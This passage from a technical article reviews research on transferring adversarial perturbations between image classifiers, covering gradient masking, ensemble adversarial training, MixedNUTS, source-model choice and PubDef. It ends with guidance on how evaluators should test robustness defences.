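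A network trained against one norm can also be adapted to another quickly. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lₚ-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021), Croce and Hein fine-tuned an L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network against L1 perturbations for three epochs. Its accuracy under L1 attack reached 70.2%, 9.9 points above the previous best, though with a larger network and extra data. Across the norms they tried, fine-tuning gave almost the same robustness as training the same architecture specifically for the target norm.

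This suggests that features learned for one norm are useful for another. It is weaker evidence about gradients, because a few epochs of training can change them a great deal. For example, LGV's five extra epochs removed a source model's robustness entirely.

An L2-trained source most likely fools an L-infinity-trained target more often than a standard source does, but less often than another L-infinity-trained source does. Transfer between elastic-trained and Lp-trained models should be weaker, because robustness to one kind of perturbation carries over poorly to the other. Both predictions are inferences from indirect evidence.

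### How to test it

Researchers could train six CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and recipe: two from different random seeds at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, two at an L2 budget of 0.5, and two with ordinary training. They would attack each robust network with examples made on the other network trained in its norm, on one trained in the other norm, and on a standard one, as well as with white-box attacks. Comparing sources on the same target removes the effect of differences in flatness between targets.

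Researchers should run the attacks in each norm over a range of budgets, and also run attacks that keep every perturbation within both 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. These perturbations are within both networks' training budgets, so any difference in success between source models can't come from one attack exceeding what the target was trained for. Attacks under both limits may be weak, so the separate L2 and L-infinity tests are still needed.

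In 2026, Wang and colleagues applied a similar principle to defended systems made of several parts. They kept the shared parts fixed and changed only the defended one. They found that attacks transferred weakly when the two versions of that part did not share robust behaviour, such as from a standard CLIP image encoder to a robust one.

Measuring gradient alignment at several points along each attack would show whether the sources' directions differ. A white-box attack that doesn't use gradients would reveal gradient masking like that in the MNIST network. If attacks from the source trained in the other norm did almost as much damage as attacks from the source trained in the target's norm, the choice of norm would matter little for transfer. If they did no more damage than attacks from the standard source, the two kinds of training would leave networks with largely separate weaknesses.

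## What should an attacker or an evaluator use as a source?

An attacker who knows whether the target is adversarially trained should usually pick a source of the same type. Someone evaluating a defence should use standard sources, robust sources and a white-box attack, because each can miss weaknesses that the others find. Comparing the results can also reveal that one of the attacks isn't working properly.

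### When a transferred attack beats a white-box one

A white-box attacker could always use a transferred perturbation, so white-box attacks should do at least as much damage as transferred ones. They did less damage against the network that Mądry and colleagues trained on single-step perturbations. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found the same problem in two ImageNet networks adversarially trained with Step-LL at a budget of 16/256. Step-LL takes one full-size step towards the class the network scores lowest.

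The table shows how often each network was wrong on clean images, under its own single-step attack, and under the same attack built on four other networks.

| Target | Clean images | White-box attack | Transferred attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, standard | 22.0% | 69.6% | 35.1–43.8% |
| Inception v3, single-step training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 35.2–36.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, standard | 19.6% | 50.7% | 30.8–38.0% |
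| Inception ResNet v2, single-step training | 19.8% | 21.4% | 25.7–31.0% |

The white-box attack raised the adversarially trained Inception v3's error rate less than five points above its clean rate, so that attack alone made the model look almost immune. The same attack built on a standard Inception v4 raised the error rate by 14.3 points.

The cause is gradient masking. Training on single-step perturbations can reach a low loss either by making the network robust, so that no permitted perturbation raises the loss much, or by bending the loss surface so sharply around each image that the gradient there is misleading. In the second case, a single step along the gradient barely raises the loss, but other perturbations of the same size still fool the network.

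Suppose that raising one colour value in an image increases a network's loss for the first two units, after which the loss falls back to where it started. Lowering the value reduces the loss slightly at first and then increases it a lot. The gradient at the original image points towards raising the value, so a single step of 16 units doesn't increase the loss. In a network without this local bump, the gradient points towards lowering the value, and a perturbation built from that gradient fools both networks.

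Tramèr and colleagues found signs of this curvature in the Inception v3 networks. The single-step attack reached about 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found on the standard network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The average cosine similarity between single-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.13 on the standard network and 0.02 on the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network had larger gradients, so a flat loss surface does not explain its apparent robustness.

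They then designed an attack that moves half the budget in a random direction and then follows the gradient. This raised the adversarially trained Inception v3's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps and no random step reached 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than one along the gradient at the original image. But the random step made perturbations transfer less well, so it is more useful for white-box tests than for transfer attacks.

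Training on this randomised attack did not solve the problem either. An MNIST network trained this way was over 90% accurate against that attack, but only 18.0% accurate under 20-step PGD.

If a transferred attack beats a white-box attack with the same perturbation size, that is a strong sign that the white-box attack is failing. If the white-box attack does better, that is weaker evidence that it is working, because both attacks could be missing perturbations that work. Networks with masked gradients also make poor sources. Perturbations from the adversarially trained Inception v3 gave the standard Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, while those from the standard Inception v3 gave it 39.2%.

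### Training on other networks' perturbations

Single-step training goes wrong because the network's weights also determine the perturbations it trains on. Ensemble adversarial training takes some of the perturbations from other networks, whose weights stay fixed. For each batch, the training program randomly picks either the current network or one of two or three pretrained networks as the source, then replaces half the images with perturbed ones. Changes to the current network can't weaken the perturbations computed from the pretrained networks, so it can reach a low loss on them only by becoming robust to them.

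Tramèr and colleagues tested the resulting networks with several attacks built on three networks not used in training. The last column gives the error rate under the most damaging of these attacks.

| Target and training | Clean images | White-box single-step attack | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, standard | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, single-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
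| Inception v3, ensemble with two other networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three other networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, standard | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble with two other networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Ensemble training made both architectures more resistant to transferred attacks. Adding a third outside network barely improved Inception v3's resistance to these attacks. It also raised the model's white-box error rate by 13 points, because the model trained on fewer of its own perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the main benefit comes from using perturbations generated independently of the network being trained, and that greater variety adds little.

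Ensemble training also reduced gradient masking, but it did not make the networks robust to white-box attacks. Iterative attacks and the attack with a random first step fooled them about as often as they fooled the networks with single-step training. These results also don't show how the networks would perform against perturbations from a strongly robust source, because the three test networks were standard.

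In a 2017 competition, entrants attacked one another's defences without access to the weights. The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 entries in the opening round, averaging 95.3% accuracy on an easy set of images. The eventual winner also averaged 95.3%, but some attacks reduced its accuracy to 11.8%. Another entry, which randomly perturbed each image before passing it to the ensemble-trained network, kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every attack. An average over many attacks can therefore hide an almost complete failure against one of them.

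### A defence with a standard network inside it

Standard sources can also expose weaknesses in a defence that does well against white-box attacks. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, combined a standard and a robust network to get the accuracy of one and the robustness of the other. The mixed model chooses the class with the highest combined score:

score for class i = (1 − α) · sᵢ + α · rᵢ

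Here sᵢ and rᵢ are the probabilities that the standard and robust networks give to class i, and α is between 0.5 and 1. The method sets the standard network's highest probability to 1 and the others to 0. It also transforms the robust network's output to widen the gap between confident and unconfident predictions.

When the two networks disagree, the answer is the robust network's choice only if that network's probability for it exceeds its probability for the standard network's choice by more than (1 − α)/α, which is 0.25 when α = 0.8. Suppose the standard network picks "bus" and the robust one gives "bus" 30%. The answer is "dog" if the robust network gives "dog" 60%, but "bus" if it gives "dog" only 50%. The method relies on robust networks usually being more confident when they are right, even under attack.

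Djilani and colleagues tested a mixed model that ranked second on the RobustBench leaderboard for ImageNet. Seven attacks from standard sources fooled it more often at 4/255 than any of three older networks with plain adversarial training. AutoAttack, however, changed 25.5% of the mixed model's predictions and between 42.9% and 50.5% of the older networks' predictions.

| Attack | Mixed model, 4/255 | Older networks, 4/255 | Mixed model, 16/255 | Older networks, 16/255 |
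|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 2.03% | 1.28–1.68% | 6.23% | 10.02–12.40% |
| DI-FGSM | 2.65% | 1.41–2.20% | 7.67% | 12.09–13.50% |
| VMI-FGSM | 2.40% | 1.24–1.89% | 9.37% | 12.50–13.72% |
| VNI-FGSM | 2.48% | 1.35–1.72% | 9.52% | 13.02–14.21% |
| SGM | 2.00% | 1.25–1.62% | 6.38% | 9.96–12.25% |
| Ghost | 1.78% | 1.21–1.69% | 6.90% | 10.52–12.48% |
| BASES (with queries) | 4.77% | 2.35–2.83% | 10.12% | 12.07–13.76% |

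Djilani and colleagues suggest that the mixed model is vulnerable to these attacks because it contains a standard network and the attacks also use standard networks as their source. The voting rule makes this plausible, since a transferred perturbation can change the standard network's prediction, and the mixed model then gives the wrong answer wherever the robust network isn't confident enough to overrule it.

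The paper presents this as a hypothesis and does not test it directly, but its results with robust sources fit it. With a standard source, the momentum attack fooled the mixed model about four times as often as it fooled a robust Swin-L, the same type of network as the mixed model's robust half. With a robust source, the attack fooled the mixed model slightly less often than it fooled the Swin-L.

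The mixed model's disadvantage against older networks depends on the attack budget. Djilani and colleagues say that their trends persist at larger budgets, but at 16/255 the mixed model resisted all seven attacks better than the older networks did. This may be because the older networks' resistance fails at that size, while the mixed model is still protected by its stronger robust network.

Researchers could test the hypothesis by recording both halves' predictions on every image where the mixed model's prediction changes. If the hypothesis is right, on most of those images the standard half's prediction should have changed while the robust half's stayed the same.

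Mixed models also need care in white-box tests, because rounding the standard network's output leaves that network with no useful gradient for an ordinary gradient attack to follow. Bai and colleagues therefore adapted their attacks to work around the rounding.

### Matching the source to the target

The study by Fenaux and colleagues, also the source of the earlier results for undefended targets, is the broadest test of how to choose a source model. The next two tables show how many percentage points each attack added to the targets' average error rate, with the CIFAR-10 figure first and ImageNet second. The last three columns are for the defended sources.

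On undefended targets (12 for CIFAR-10 and 68 for ImageNet):

| Attack | Undefended source | Least robust | Median | Most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admix | 90.3 / 46.9 | 18.7 / 5.6 | 19.9 / 9.2 | 25.9 / 8.3 |
| AutoAttack | 90.6 / 27.0 | 10.2 / 1.6 | 10.6 / 4.5 | 13.7 / 3.9 |
| BIA | 39.9 / 26.3 | 1.7 / 0.6 | 9.4 / 0.4 | 3.2 / 0.0 |
| CDTP | 75.8 / 39.0 | 6.3 / 1.7 | 1.6 / 1.4 | 1.7 / 1.0 |
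| LGV | 92.5 / 38.9 | 46.0 / 22.2 | 85.9 / 30.8 | 89.5 / 31.9 |
| OPS | 81.6 / 43.7 | 10.2 / 4.1 | 9.6 / 7.2 | 13.5 / 6.9 |
| PGN | 89.4 / 41.4 | 13.4 / 6.3 | 19.5 / 9.5 | 20.7 / 8.2 |
| SSAH | 3.3 / 1.6 | 9.7 / 0.0 | 7.4 / −0.2 | 5.1 / −0.2 |
| VNI-FGSM | 79.6 / 33.9 | 16.3 / 6.2 | 23.8 / 10.6 | 26.8 / 9.8 |
| Average | 71.4 / 33.2 | 14.7 / 5.4 | 20.9 / 8.2 | 22.2 / 7.8 |

On defended targets (66 for CIFAR-10 and 17 for ImageNet):

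| Attack | Undefended source | Least robust | Median | Most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admix | 4.3 / 2.2 | 11.7 / 5.5 | 15.6 / 7.6 | 15.5 / 8.2 |
| AutoAttack | 1.6 / 0.9 | 6.9 / 2.1 | 12.8 / 4.8 | 11.6 / 4.9 |
| BIA | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.2 / 0.7 | 0.8 / −0.2 | 0.7 / −0.1 |
| CDTP | 1.0 / 0.7 | 2.9 / 1.7 | 1.7 / 0.9 | 2.4 / 0.7 |
| LGV | 3.1 / 1.9 | 9.3 / 2.2 | 6.4 / 2.5 | 3.8 / 4.1 |
| OPS | 4.6 / 3.7 | 9.1 / 4.8 | 10.1 / 6.8 | 10.6 / 7.1 |
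| PGN | 3.7 / 1.9 | 10.6 / 6.3 | 16.0 / 7.7 | 13.6 / 7.0 |
| SSAH | 0.1 / 1.5 | 2.3 / 1.5 | 0.5 / −0.2 | 0.6 / −0.2 |
| VNI-FGSM | 3.4 / 1.7 | 10.3 / 6.0 | 17.2 / 8.1 | 15.6 / 7.7 |
| Average | 2.5 / 1.7 | 7.2 / 3.4 | 9.0 / 4.2 | 8.3 / 4.4 |

Attacks from defended sources did more damage to defended targets on average, although undefended sources did more damage to undefended targets, as reported earlier. An evaluation that uses only undefended sources would therefore make these defences look safer than they are. On CIFAR-10, the strongest attack from an undefended source added 4.6 points to the defended targets' error rate, while the strongest from a defended source added 17.2. On ImageNet, the increases were 3.7 and 8.2 points, respectively.

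BIA and SSAH are exceptions on ImageNet, where both did slightly better against defended targets when the source was undefended. They added at most 1.5 points with any source, so the choice hardly matters for them. SSAH is also an exception on undefended CIFAR-10 targets, where it did better with all three defended sources than with an undefended one.

Including LGV probably makes the defended sources look better against undefended targets. Without it, the undefended sources' average lead over the best defended source grows from 49 to 55 points on CIFAR-10 and from 25 to 27 on ImageNet.

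#### When the attacker doesn't know the target

Wrongly assuming that the target is defended weakens an attack more than wrongly assuming that it is undefended. With VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, an undefended source beats the median defended source by 23.3 points on undefended targets and loses to it by 6.4 points on defended ones. The undefended source therefore does more damage on average if the chance that the target is undefended exceeds 6.4 ÷ (23.3 + 6.4), or about 22%. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives about 20%. An attacker who can submit two images could instead build one on each type of source.

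A slightly robust source might be a good compromise. Such sources beat standard ones in Springer and colleagues' targeted attacks and in Awad and colleagues' attacks at 16/255, but neither result shows that they would work well in untargeted attacks at 4/255.

#### Does a more robust source work better on defended targets?

Fenaux and colleagues ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under white-box AutoAttack and divided the ranking into ten groups. They used one randomly chosen model from each group to attack all the other defended models with the nine attacks. For each attack, the correlation between the source's robustness and the damage it caused was between −0.5 and 0.5. They conclude that the source's robustness is not a significant factor.

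Ten sources are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. At that sample size, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.86. A correlation can also miss a pattern in which damage rises and then falls as the source becomes more robust, which Springer et al. and Zhang et al. found on standard targets. The models also differed in architecture and training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training budget.

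In the table for defended targets, the least robust source was weaker than the other two on both datasets with each of the four strongest attacks (Admix, OPS, PGN and VNI-FGSM). This is only one source per dataset, but it is a reason not to pick a defended source at random. A higher place on the leaderboard doesn't guarantee a better source, though, since the median source did better on average than the most robust one on CIFAR-10.

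#### Does hiding the defence help?

If attackers do better with a source model of the same type as the target, developers might gain by keeping the target's type secret. Fenaux and colleagues modelled this as a zero-sum game in which the attacker's payoff is the target's error rate. In the secret version, both sides choose at the same time and can randomise their choices. In the open version, the developer commits to one type of model and the attacker responds.

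The table gives the payoffs for VNI-FGSM on ImageNet.

| Source | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

In the open version, the developer uses a defended model, the attacker matches it, and the error rate is 36.41%. In the secret version, the developer's best strategy is to use an undefended model 21.5% of the time, and the attacker's is to use an undefended source 5.3% of the time. The error rate is then 36.07%, which is 0.34 points lower. On CIFAR-10, secrecy doesn't help against the same attack, because a defended model is better for the developer whichever source the attacker uses.

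Secrecy helped in 11 of the 18 combinations of dataset and attack, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the attack, secrecy helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet and did not help on CIFAR-10.

Part of this small benefit arises because the payoff counts every error, and undefended models make fewer errors on clean images. If the payoff counted only the errors that the attack adds, secrecy would help in just 4 of the 11 cases, and for VNI-FGSM on ImageNet the developer would always use a defended model.

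The analysis shows that disclosing a model's type can help an attacker who uses the information well. But it is weak evidence that secrecy is a useful defence, because keeping the type secret matters far less than whether the model is defended.

### Training against public sources

If most attackers use a downloaded public network as their source, a developer could train specifically against such networks. Sitawarin and colleagues do this with PubDef, assuming that the attacker can't see the target's weights, train a source or send many queries.

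PubDef trains on fixed PGD perturbations from a few public networks, one from each of the training groups described earlier. For CIFAR-10, it starts with the public network most robust to each of L-infinity attacks, L2 attacks and corruptions such as blur, plus one standard network. The developer then replaces any of these if another network from the same group is a more damaging source. Ensemble adversarial training instead combined the target's own perturbations with perturbations from standard networks.

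Sitawarin and colleagues tested PubDef with 11 attack methods on 24 public sources, half standard and half robust. The table gives accuracy under the most damaging of the 264 combinations. The adversarially trained networks have the same architecture as the PubDef ones.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 85.3% | 68.8% |
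| CIFAR-10 | PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 81.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 68.8% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | PubDef | 76.2% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| ImageNet | PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef beat adversarial training on both measures, and it kept most of its protection against sources and attacks that it had not trained on. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under the worst of all 264 attacks was 1.7 points lower than under the attacks used in training. The difference was 1.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 points on ImageNet.

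The mix of sources mattered more than their number. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the L2-robust source lowered accuracy under the worst attack by 28.5 points, and leaving out the corruption-robust source lowered it by 31.7. Training on all 24 sources instead of four raised accuracy under the worst attack by only about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount.

Sitawarin and colleagues trained classifiers on adversarial examples from a single source model. Training with an L2-robust source gave over 80% accuracy against attacks from L-infinity-robust sources, but training with an L-infinity-robust source gave little protection against attacks from L2-robust ones. An evaluator who uses only L-infinity-trained networks as robust sources could therefore miss serious weaknesses.

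PubDef offers almost no protection outside its intended setting. White-box PGD with enough steps reduced its accuracy to 0%. Square Attack with 1,000 queries reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for the adversarially trained network. Adding random noise to each image raised PubDef's accuracy under this attack to 79.8%, slightly above the 78.9% that adversarial training reached with the same noise.

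Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could collect data and train a private source. The 264 attacks don't measure this risk, because they all start from public networks. A harder test would use attacks built on a second PubDef network, trained from different random weights with the same public sources.

### What a sound test includes

Tramèr and colleagues advise researchers to test every defence with both white-box and transferred attacks. Later results support using both standard and robust models as sources for the transferred attacks.

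- **Standard sources** represent an attacker who downloads an ordinary network. They can reveal gradient masking, and they can expose a standard network inside a mixed defence. Low success from these sources doesn't show that the target is robust, because they give poor directions for attacking robust networks.
- **Robust sources** represent an attacker who knows or guesses that the target is defended. They should include networks trained against different norms and, if possible, a separately trained copy of the defence. Low success still doesn't rule out weaknesses that are specific to the target.
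- **A white-box attack** searches for the target's own weaknesses and shows what could happen if the weights leaked. It can fail because of masked or missing gradients, so evaluators should adapt it to the defence and add an attack that doesn't use gradients. High success doesn't show that an outsider could find the same perturbations, as the PubDef results make clear.

All attacks should use the same images, norm and budget, because otherwise a transferred attack could beat the white-box attack just by using larger perturbations. Evaluators should also report the target's clean accuracy and the result of the most damaging attack from each type of source. If a transferred attack beats the white-box attack at the same budget, they should fix the white-box attack before drawing conclusions about robustness.
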